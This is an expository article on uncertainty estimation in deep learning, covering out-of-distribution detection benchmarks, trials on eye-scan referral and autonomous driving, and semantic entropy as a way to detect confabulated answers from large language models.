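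A generative network was trained to make pictures that look like the training images but belong to none of the classes. One part of its objective kept the pictures visually close to real ones, and another rewarded high mutual information in an ensemble of classifiers. The generated pictures contain jumbled patches of familiar objects. The table gives AUROCs for five-member ensembles trained on ImageNet, scored by predictive entropy.

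| Network | Textures | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Species | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B-16) | 98.3 | 98.2 | 95.1 | 75.6 | 88.1 |
| Larger vision transformer (ViT-L-16) | 99.2 | 98.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 | 88.6 |
| 50-layer residual network | 68.3 | 67.4 | 62.5 | 59.8 | 60.1 |

A detector that scored above 98 on textures scored about 88 on the generated pictures. Real photographs from the Species collection were even harder, so a demanding test does not require generated images.

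A second generated set changed the look of each image but not what it showed, so the labels stayed valid. On ordinary ImageNet images, the smaller transformer's confidence differed from its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average. The gap was 26.2 points on the altered images, compared with 18.6 for the worst standard type of corruption. The generator had learned to produce images on which an ensemble agreed, which in effect favored images that models would get wrong with high confidence.

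Mukhoti and colleagues also defend the older tests. Methods that did well on the generated pictures broadly did well on the conventional collections too, so a saturated benchmark may still rank methods correctly. But they had to assume that conventional benchmarks predict detection in real use, and their own test is partly circular because they selected the pictures by mutual information. An ensemble's high uncertainty on these pictures may show only that its members disagree about the same images as another ensemble's members do.

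### Scoring errors instead of unfamiliarity

A safety monitor is meant to stop bad outputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore proposed scoring monitors on whether they reject wrong predictions and accept right ones. They call an input "out-of-model-scope" if the network does not classify it correctly. This label depends on the network, whereas the usual test is based only on which dataset an image came from.

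Their example of brightened photographs makes the difference clear. An ordinary network classified 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its accuracy fell as the images got brighter. Suppose a test set has 1,000 original images and 1,000 brightened ones, and a perfect detector flags every brightened image and no others. Its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs is 100. Its value as a monitor follows from the accuracies that Guérin and colleagues reported:

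| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Share of all errors flagged | Share of flagged images that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

At the lowest setting, four out of five alarms would reject a correct answer, and about a quarter of the errors would go undetected. It is also unclear whether these mildly brightened images should count as out-of-distribution.

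Guérin and colleagues simulated perfect detectors of this kind on 27 pairs of datasets with two network architectures. The pairs covered new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. With new classes, every alarm was justified, because the network cannot correctly label a class it was not trained on. But in most of these cases the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all on familiar images. It missed more with altered images and attacks.

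They then compared six real monitors across the 54 combinations, and the rankings changed with the test. A monitor that draws a box around each class's training features clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar inputs. This limits the defence by Mukhoti and colleagues, who compared rankings only across tests of unfamiliarity. DDU's density was likewise good at detecting other datasets but poor at detecting errors.

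Later work on monitoring has taken up the proposal. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, adopted the criterion because it avoids defining what counts as out-of-distribution. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a study of camera-based landing, calls detection of unfamiliar inputs at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

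The error criterion also has limits. Any signal that predicts mistakes scores well on it, including noise in the image, so a good score supports an estimate of total uncertainty but not specifically of epistemic uncertainty. The criterion also requires labels and counts every mistake as equally serious. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar images in the error test, because a test with only familiar images would leave out the cases that motivated the safety argument.

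### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

The AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose 1% of a system's inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of them and 10% of normal inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 990 of the 9,900 normal ones. Only 95 of the 1,085 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

The general formula follows from Bayes' rule, in a form that Zhang and Wischik give. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is unfamiliar and an alarm is $R$ times as likely on an unfamiliar input as on a normal one, then

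$$p(\text{unfamiliar} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha R}}$$

In this example $R = 0.95/0.10 = 9.5$.

| Share of inputs that are unfamiliar | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

The top row corresponds to a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, where the detector looks excellent. If its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 98, roughly what DDU achieved on house numbers. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar and the detector catches 95% of them, it must flag fewer than 1% of familiar inputs for half its alarms to be correct.

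When unfamiliar inputs are rare, detecting them can also catch only a small share of errors. Suppose a network is wrong on 6.3% of familiar inputs, as the CIFAR-10 network was, and always wrong on unfamiliar ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, the network makes about 624 errors on familiar inputs and 100 on unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would then catch only about 14% of all errors. It could still be worth having if those errors were much more harmful than the others, but the AUROC doesn't measure harm.

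### What would validate an estimate

The test can reasonably be defended as a necessary check. When an input belongs to a class the network has no label for, any answer is wrong, and a low uncertainty estimate fails to flag the error. Failure on new classes is therefore a weakness, even if the estimate accurately reflects the posterior. The same reasoning does not apply to brightened images of trucks, for which low uncertainty may be correct.

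The test is also useful where errors cannot yet be measured. A carmaker cannot collect labelled errors from situations that no car has met, but it can check that the system reacts to some inputs outside its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) includes such detection among the methods needed to show that an autonomous system is safe throughout its life. Engineers may also want to know that a hospital has changed its scanner, even while the predictions are still right. These are good reasons to use a detector, but they do not show that its score measures what the model has yet to learn, which other tests can address more directly.

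One way to test an uncertainty estimate is to measure the model's errors on shifted inputs. Researchers label a set of these inputs and check whether the estimate gives wrong predictions higher uncertainty than right ones, and whether stated probabilities match actual error rates. Ideally the set would mix familiar, altered and new kinds of input in the proportions expected in use. Results for the rare kinds would also be reported separately, so that results for the common ones do not hide them.

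Another way to test the estimate is to measure how much it improves decisions. Suppose that leaving an unfamiliar case to the machine carries a loss of 20 and a needless referral carries a loss of 1. About nine in every 100 alarms from the detector above are real, so ignoring 100 alarms would lead to a total loss of about 175, while referring them all would lead to a loss of about 91. The alarms are therefore worth acting on even though nine out of ten are wrong, but they would not be if a needless referral carried a loss of 3. A trial that measures such losses should also include a simpler rule that refers the same number of cases.

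The test closest to the definition of epistemic uncertainty is to supply the missing data. Researchers would label some of the unfamiliar inputs, retrain the network, and measure its uncertainty and errors on other inputs of the same kind. If the original uncertainty reflected missing knowledge, both should fall, and by more than if the researchers had added the same number of familiar examples. An estimate that had merely reacted to plain backgrounds would stay high. The test has to measure errors too, because a score like DDU's automatically falls near new training examples, whether or not the network has learned to classify them.

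## Trials on eye scans and driving

OATML researchers tested whether uncertainty estimates could prevent harmful decisions in automated scan analysis and self-driving cars, two settings that Gal's thesis had named. The medical tests used photographs of the retina to look for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The driving tests used a simulator and recordings of journeys.

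### Referring uncertain scans to a doctor

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) presents a benchmark based on selective prediction. A network gives each scan a probability of sight-threatening disease. A program then ranks the scans by predictive entropy and refers a fixed share of the most uncertain ones to a doctor, and the researchers measure the network's accuracy on the rest. If uncertainty is higher on the scans the network misclassifies, accuracy should rise as the program refers more scans, whereas referring scans at random should leave accuracy unchanged.

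The training set had 35,126 scans from a competition on the website Kaggle. Specialists had graded each scan from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced disease), and the researchers counted grade 2 and above as sight-threatening. They tested the networks on other scans from the competition and on the APTOS collection from India, which came from a different population and cameras. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

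| Method | Kaggle, no referral | Kaggle, half referred | India, no referral | India, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.2 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| Mean-field inference | 84.3 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 81.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| MC dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 87.1 |
| Random referral | 84.2 | 84.8 | 76.9 | 76.9 |

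The rows for the ordinary network and MC dropout come from the same trained networks, so the difference between them is the effect of averaging 100 random passes. Without referral, the two were almost equally accurate. With half the scans referred, MC dropout was five percentage points more accurate on the Kaggle scans and nearly seven on the Indian ones. High accuracy is easy to reach here, because only 19.2% of the Kaggle test scans showed sight-threatening disease, and a program that called every eye healthy would score 80.8%.

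The methods ranked differently than they had on small regression benchmarks, where an earlier comparison had put mean-field inference well above MC dropout. Filos and colleagues suggested that researchers had tuned some methods so heavily on those simple datasets that their uncertainty estimates no longer generalized to other tasks.

### A stronger network and two kinds of shift

In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) extended the benchmark with a network about ten times as large. They compared six kinds of network, each alone and in ensembles of three, and tried more than 400 configurations. They wrote that Bayesian deep learning had held the promise of making models more reliable in safety-critical uses, but that "existing Bayesian deep learning methods fall short of this promise". They said this was because researchers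 kept testing new methods on unrealistic tasks.

On familiar scans, Bayesian methods added less to the better network. Referring half the scans raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 88.6% to 95.9%, and MC dropout's from 90.9% to 97.4%. Referral narrowed MC dropout's lead from 2.3 points to 1.5, whereas in 2019 it had widened the lead from almost nothing to five points.

In the first shifted test, the researchers trained models on scans with moderate disease at most and tested them on 3,524 scans with severe or more advanced disease. All of these patients needed a doctor, so each error was a missed case. The last column of the table gives the AUROC for using predictive entropy to distinguish these scans from ones like those in the training data.

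| Method | Severe cases recognised, no referral | With half referred | AUROC for detecting the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 34.9 |
| Ordinary network | 74.4% | 93.2% | 44.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 89.8% | 56.8 |
| Mean-field inference | 71.5% | 86.7% | 51.3 |
| Ensemble of radial mean-field networks | 54.4% | 58.0% | 79.7 |

MC dropout performed best on this task, although it was the worst at detecting the shift. It was usually more certain about severe scans than about familiar ones, and this certainty was usually justified because severe disease often shows the same signs as moderate disease in a stronger form. The radial networks, a variant of mean-field inference with a different sampling scheme, detected the shift well but missed 42% of the severe cases they kept. A benchmark that scored only detection would have ranked the radial networks above MC dropout,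 despite their worse performance on the task.

The referral rates in this test do not translate directly into a clinic's workload. "Half referred" means half of the severe scans, whereas a clinic would rank all its patients together and leave the missed cases with low uncertainty to the model. Band and colleagues found many such cases for the ordinary network and for mean-field inference, and considered them particularly dangerous because no doctor would see the scans.

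The second test used American scans for training and 2,929 Indian scans as the shifted data. The AUROC in this table measures how well the network separates diseased eyes from healthy ones among the scans it keeps.

| Method | US accuracy, no referral | US accuracy, half referred | Indian accuracy, no referral | Indian accuracy, half referred | Indian AUROC, no referral | Indian AUROC, 70% referred |
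|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.6 | 95.9 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 92.2 | 55.4 |
| MC dropout | 90.9 | 97.4 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 65.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 97.2 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 94.2 | 67.4 |
| Mean-field inference | 85.7 | 94.5 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 91.4 | 93.0 |
| Mean-field ensemble | 87.8 | 95.4 | 87.0 | 93.7 | 93.2 | 94.2 |

For most methods, referral lowered the AUROC on Indian scans, and Band and colleagues judged referral by uncertainty no better than random referral. The accuracies imply that referring half the scans caught about 86% of MC dropout's errors on American scans but only 55% on Indian ones, close to the 50% that random referral would catch. The verdict is too harsh for the deep ensemble, since referral caught about 70% of its errors on the Indian scans. Accuracy can stay high while the AUROC drops sharply if most of the remaining scans belong to one class,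 because a few confident mistakes in the other class then have a large effect on the AUROC.

A hospital might not have noticed the problem. On the Indian scans, the AUROC before referral was higher than on the American ones, and almost every method met the British National Health Service's standard for automated screening, which is 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Only the dropout networks met it on the American scans. MC dropout was also usually more certain about the Indian scans, since its entropy had an AUROC of 37.6 for telling them from American ones. A clinic that kept a threshold chosen on American scans would probably refer a smaller share of Indian patients, even though the network made more mistakes on them.

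Mean-field inference trailed MC dropout on Indian scans in 2019 but was well ahead of it after referral in the later study. The two studies used different networks, image processing and tuning, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. The reversal makes it hard to choose a method for a new hospital from published rankings.

Band and colleagues used a few hundred labelled Indian scans to choose each method's settings, without training any network on them. Accuracy improved, and the uncertainty became more useful for referral. This remedy requires knowing where the system will be used and collecting some labels there first, so it would not help with an unexpected shift.

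### Choosing the path whose worst score is best

The early case for uncertainty in self-driving cars had rested on a hypothetical junction. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tested a working planner in a simulator. Their method, robust imitative planning, learns from recordings of an expert driver and works as follows:

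1. Train several networks separately on the recordings. Given a scene $x$, network $k$ assigns a probability density $q_k(y \mid x)$ to any path $y$, a sequence of future positions. A high density means that the expert would be likely to drive that way.
2. In a new scene, score a candidate path with every network and keep only its lowest score.
3. Add a term that rewards paths ending near the destination $G$.
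4. Adjust the path by gradient descent to raise the total, then steer along the best path found.

The planner therefore solves

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \Big[\min_k \log q_k(y \mid x) + \log p(G \mid y)\Big]$$

Suppose three networks score three paths that end equally close to the destination. These scores are invented.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Worst score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
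| A | −1 | −10 | −8 | −10 | −6.3 |
| B | −9 | −1 | −7 | −9 | −5.7 |
| C | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2.7 |

A car using only network 1 would take path A, and one using only network 2 would take path B. If the scene is unfamiliar, either choice may be due to chance in training. The planner takes path C, which no network scores as unlikely. A milder version of the method uses the average score and also chooses path C here. The warning signal is the variance of the chosen path's scores across the networks.

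The researchers trained every system on demonstrations from the simulator's autopilot in one simulated town. They then tested the systems on their CARNOVEL benchmark, which uses roads unlike any in that town. A trial counted as a success if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

| System | Odd-angled turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
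| Single imitative network | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Learning by Cheating | 0% | 50% | 8% | 20% |
| Robust planning, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% | 65% |
| Robust planning, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% | 63% |

The single imitative network and Learning by Cheating, both from earlier research, had scored almost 100% on the simulator's standard challenge, which tests systems on the kinds of scenario they trained on. Robust planning did better than both on every unfamiliar task. A control that used the most optimistic network in the ensemble scored only 6% on roundabouts, so the gain came from how the planner used the networks' disagreement, not just from having several networks. Pessimistic planning did not always beat averaging, and even the best planner failed on most roundabouts.

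The method also did well on recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore, where the task was to predict a path without driving it. In Boston, the worst-score version missed the true positions by 3.29 metres on average, compared with 3.64 for the single network. But the researchers did not control how those data were split, so this test is weak evidence of how the method handles unfamiliar scenes.

### Asking for help

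To test the warning signal, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash for each method and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before impact. They based this interval on research into drivers' reaction times. The variance across the ensemble was a useful predictor of crashes, but the single network's score for its path was not.

An adaptive version of the planner requests a path from an expert when the variance of its chosen path exceeds a threshold. The car follows the expert's path, and the program adds it to the training data and immediately updates the networks. The researchers used validation data to set a threshold that allowed a chosen rate of missed warnings. On the hardest tasks, the success rate rose as the expert supplied more demonstrations.

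The "expert" was again the simulator's autopilot, which always responds instantly. A human driver might be distracted and would need time to understand the scene and take over, and the experiment did not test whether four seconds is enough. Filos and colleagues also warned that the adaptive version needs many demonstrations and can lose old skills as it learns new ones, and left both problems to later work.

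### Real traffic and weather

The planner's ensembles worked less well as a warning system on real traffic. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) released 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded by the self-driving fleet of the technology company Yandex. A model is given the first five seconds of a scene and predicts where vehicles will go in the next five. The researchers trained models on Moscow scenes without rain or snow. The shifted test scenes came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and included bad weather.

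Predictions got worse in the new cities, and the average error of one five-member ensemble rose by about a quarter. Yet the uncertainty scores separated shifted scenes from familiar ones with an AUROC of only 51 to 53, barely better than guessing. Malinin and colleagues suggested that other drivers' intentions are so hard to predict everywhere that this aleatoric uncertainty masked the effect of the new location. CARNOVEL's roundabouts and hills also differed much more from the training data than a second city does.

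One type of network predicted the vehicles' movements better than another by the main error measure. The ranking reversed when a simulated expert corrected the most uncertain predictions, because the second type's uncertainty was a better guide to its mistakes.

*Shifts* also has a weather task that separates detecting shifted data from picking out acceptable predictions, two uses of uncertainty that detection benchmarks tend to conflate. An ensemble of decision-tree models predicted the type of precipitation, and the shifted data came from colder climates and a later season. Mutual information detected the shift with an AUROC of 83, compared with 67 for predictive entropy. The ensemble's plain confidence was slightly better than mutual information at picking out acceptable predictions, scoring 58.2 against 57.0 on a 100-point scale. A forecaster would therefore use mutual information to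 detect changed conditions and confidence to decide which forecasts to withhold.

### Fair comparisons and pretrained models

*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reported that nobody had yet published a broad comparison of uncertainty methods on real applications, and that most research papers did not test on real-world data at all. Nado, Band and colleagues at Google, OATML and elsewhere tried to make such comparisons easier with *Uncertainty Baselines* (2021), a shared library of 19 methods and 9 tasks, including retinopathy, with tested code and recorded settings. They were responding to repeated findings that simple methods often win when properly tuned. They name no best method in their paper, and they left the labels off its example chart to discourage readers from using it to rank the methods.

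Google and OATML researchers then asked whether large pretrained models would solve the problem. *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) added a low-compute form of ensembling and a modified final layer, such as the Gaussian process used in SNGP, to one pretrained image model and one pretrained text model. Across 40 datasets, larger models and more pretraining data generally made the models more reliable. Making a single network larger usually helped more than combining four smaller ones for about the same compute.

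A model's AUROC for detecting new classes had a correlation of 0.99 with how well it had learned its pretraining data. Tran and colleagues inferred that good predictions may matter more for detection than good uncertainty estimates. This is another reason not to treat a high detection score as proof that a method measures epistemic uncertainty.

Pretraining did not bring its usual benefits on retinopathy. On familiar American scans, the pretrained models with the Plex additions reached about 90% accuracy. In the earlier benchmark, where the models were trained from scratch, the best single network reached 90.9% and the best ensemble 91.6%. This may be because retinal scans look little like the web photographs used for pretraining. The additions improved results after referral on both the Indian and the severe scans. But on the Indian scans, every model's accuracy stopped rising steadily beyond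 some referral rate. Tran and colleagues concluded that, past that point, the models were too confident about mistakes and not confident enough about correct answers.

### Evidence from clinics and roads

None of these tests followed new patients or journeys after a system went into use. The retinopathy studies used stored scans that specialists had already graded. They scored only the scans that the network did not refer to doctors, so they did not measure how accurately or quickly doctors read the referred ones, or whether any patient kept more of their sight. Referred scans may also be hard for doctors to read, since many have blur or other camera faults. The driving studies used either simulated cars or past journeys.

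Yandex used the weather data in *Shifts* for its live forecasts, and its test fleet recorded the traffic data. But Malinin and colleagues trained their ensembles as baselines for other researchers, and they did not report that Yandex used the resulting uncertainty scores to run its forecasts or its fleet.

The papers from 2025 and 2026 in *AI safety and AI for Good*, a list of OATML's publications, mostly concern attacks on language models and defences against them, and the medical ones study language models. None describes a clinic that uses these methods to refer eye scans or a road vehicle that plans with them. A company could be using MC dropout or an ensemble without publishing the fact, but the group's own publications report no measured benefit to patients or road users from either line of research.

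## How semantic entropy detects invented answers in language models

OATML researchers developed semantic entropy, which measures how much a large language model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question several times. High variation is a sign that the model is making its answer up. The measure compares meanings because the model answers in free text and can word the same answer in many ways. An eye-scan classifier doesn't have this problem, since it chooses from a short list of labels and a program can compute its uncertainty from a few probabilities.

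The method targets only some of the errors that people call hallucinations. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Nature, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues called these errors confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary because they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Confabulations exclude mistakes that a model makes consistently because of bad training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward.

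### Wording and meaning

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a program draws one of them. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) used a small example in *Semantic Uncertainty* to explain why the entropy of this distribution over strings of text is a misleading measure of uncertainty. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy is still 0.94, although the model now gives Paris a probability of 0.9. Merging the two Paris answers lowers the entropy to 0.33.

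Length also distorts string entropy. An answer of ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total probability of about 0.35, so long answers look uncertain even when every token is likely. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens, although this has little theoretical justification. Kuhn and colleagues found that the correction mattered on a dataset with answers of varied length but made no difference on one with uniformly short answers.

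### The procedure

Semantic entropy takes four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question from the same model. The main Nature experiments used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model judges whether each of two answers entails the other in the context of the question. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
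3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, where $P(C_i \mid x)$ is the rescaled probability of group $C_i$:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x) \log P(C_i \mid x)$$

When a company does not reveal its model's token probabilities, a "discrete" version of semantic entropy can estimate each group's probability from its share of the sampled answers. This version performed about as well in the Nature tests.

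Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers, all equally probable. Their string entropy is $\log 10$, or 2.30 nats, whatever they mean.

| Meanings among the ten answers | String entropy (nats) | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning | 2.30 | 0 |
| Three meanings, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Ten meanings | 2.30 | 2.30 |

In the middle row, the three groups contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 nats.

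The formula in the 2023 paper averaged $-\log P$ over the groups without weighting them, so a rare meaning counted as much as a common one. With that formula, the middle row would have scored 1.34. The weighted version gave much better results, according to OATML's 2024 blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which has the same title as the Nature paper.

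### Tests on short answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of openly available models, on trivia questions from TriviaQA and on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. Semantic entropy separated the largest model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 83 on TriviaQA and 77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings among ten answers gave AUROCs of 79 and 66, respectively. On TriviaQA, the model's answers had an average of 3.9 distinct meanings when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

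In the Nature paper, Farquhar and colleagues tested six newer models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, Wikipedia articles, Google searches, the life sciences and elementary-school arithmetic. Some datasets came with passages containing the answers, but they withheld these because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes to study. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. The table gives averages over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

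| Method | How it scores an answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over groups of meanings | 79.0 |
| P(True) | Shows the model its sampled answers and reads the probability it gives to the main one being true | 69.8 |
| Naive entropy | String entropy, corrected for length | 69.1 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict correct answers | 68.7 |

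Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 78 and 81 across all model families and sizes. It needed no labelled examples, whereas P(True) received up to 20 in its prompt and embedding regression was trained on them. Embedding regression got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, which is a serious weakness in a warning signal for unfamiliar questions. Still, at an AUROC of 79, semantic entropy is higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about a fifth of the time.

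The researchers also had a program refuse to answer the most uncertain questions and measured the accuracy of the remaining answers. Averaged over all refusal rates, semantic entropy gave higher accuracy than any baseline. They regard their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the tests also counted consistent errors that it was not designed to catch. But all errors matter to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, so the measured figures are more useful for that purpose.

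### Examination questions in obstetrics

In *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*, Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, including Gal (2025), tested the method on about 1,650 questions from British specialist examinations in obstetrics and gynaecology. The questions came from a private collection, so OpenAI's GPT-4o is unlikely to have been trained on them. The researchers removed the multiple-choice options and had GPT-4o answer each question ten times. It got half of them right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 76, compared with 62 for perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of an answer's tokens.

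Three specialists then checked 105 of the questions. Semantic entropy scored 97 by their marking. When all ten answers fell into one group, the specialists marked that group's answer right 90% of the time. When the answers fell into two groups, they marked the larger group's answer right 11% of the time.

One reason to be cautious about the 97 is that the grouping was fully correct for only 30% of the questions. The specialists also marked the answer with the lowest perplexity, and judged it right only 57% of the time when there was just one group. If all ten answers in that group had meant the same thing, this figure should have matched the 90%, so either the grouping or the marking was unreliable. The study also used examination questions, so it did not test whether warnings would have changed a doctor's decision or a patient's outcome.

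### Grouping errors and graded similarity

The entailment check can be too strict or too loose. When a LLaMA 2 model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The check put these in separate groups, so the program wrongly flagged a confabulation. In another case, the check treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. OATML recommends checking real examples before relying on the method. In the 2023 study, the check agreed with human labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, but the obstetrics results suggest that it can do much worse on specialist text.

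*Kernel Language Entropy* reduces the dependence on yes-or-no grouping. *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) records how similar each pair of answers is in a matrix, scales the matrix so that its diagonal sums to 1, and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

For two answers with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. Unrelated answers give 0.69 nats, the same as two equal groups, and identical answers give zero. If "1998" and "1 October 1998" had a similarity of 0.8, the score would be 0.33. This removes the need to classify the two dates as the same answer or different ones, but the score still depends on another model or formula to measure their similarity.

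*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) objects to the probabilities used in semantic entropy rather than the grouping of answers. It argues that semantic entropy is unreliable because small changes to a model can greatly change the probability of a given text. This objection partly applies to the discrete version too, because the same probabilities determine how often each answer appears in the sample.

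### The cost of sampling

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. The program also has to compare the answers it generates. Comparing ten answers can involve up to 45 pairs, each checked in both directions, although far fewer checks are needed when the answers form only a few groups. In Christ Church's *AI 'hallucination' research led by Yarin Gal and team appears in Nature*, Gal called the extra computation "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. More computation is needed for a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer, since every sample repeats the reasoning.

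Using fewer samples saves money but misses more of the variation. A meaning that the model produces 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of being absent from ten samples and about a 59% chance of being absent from five.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a method that avoids sampling once a system is in use. A researcher first computes semantic entropy for a set of questions by sampling, and labels each question as high or low. A linear classifier, called a probe, then learns to predict the label from the model's hidden states, which are the vectors the model computes while processing the text. The probe can make its prediction before the model has written any of its answer, so a system could refuse the question or look up a source first. Training the probe doesn't require knowing the right answers. But because the probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, even a perfect one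 would miss the errors that semantic entropy misses.

### Longer texts

A biography contains many claims, and two versions of it may agree on some and differ on others. Regenerated sentences are also hard to compare, because one may describe the person's family and the next their profession. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a language model split each biography into single claims and, for each claim, write six questions it might answer. The model that wrote the biography then answered each question three times. For each question, they computed the discrete semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim, then averaged the results over the six questions.

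"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" reports a test of the method on biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Of 150 claims, 45 were false. Semantic entropy detected the false claims better than either a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy once the program had rejected more than a fifth of the claims. Most of the method's errors came from questions that didn't target the claim being checked.

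This check happens after the text is finished, when an early mistake may already have led to others. For example, a model that names the wrong university in a biography may go on to invent a career there. Li, Channing and colleagues (2026), in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, moved the check into the writing process. The model writes one segment at a time, and a detector based on semantic uncertainty accepts or rejects it. The model rewrites rejected segments and builds only on accepted ones. The method needs no web search or database, though it could work with them.

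Li and colleagues report that this substantially reduced hallucinations on standard benchmarks without making the texts less informative. However, repeated attempts give false segments more chances to pass. If a model has no correct information about a topic, every attempt may be false. A detector that independently misses one false segment in five would then accept one within five attempts about two-thirds of the time. A system could limit this by leaving the segment out after a few rejections.

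### Errors that do not vary

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, all its answers fall into one group and semantic entropy is zero, so the method misses the error. About one in ten of the unanimous answers in the obstetrics check was wrong. Farquhar and colleagues state this limit, and Farquhar has said that the most dangerous AI failures are confident and systematic.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), by Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues in Oxford's engineering department, examines how much these errors matter. It compares semantic entropy with a probe trained on labelled examples to predict whether an answer would be correct. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA.

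| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 88.4 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 84.4 | 88.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 82.3 | 75.0 |

Semantic entropy did better than the probe on two models and worse on one. For Qwen3, many questions had a semantic entropy of almost exactly zero, some answered correctly and others incorrectly. The probe gave these questions a range of scores and often rated the wrong answers as riskier.

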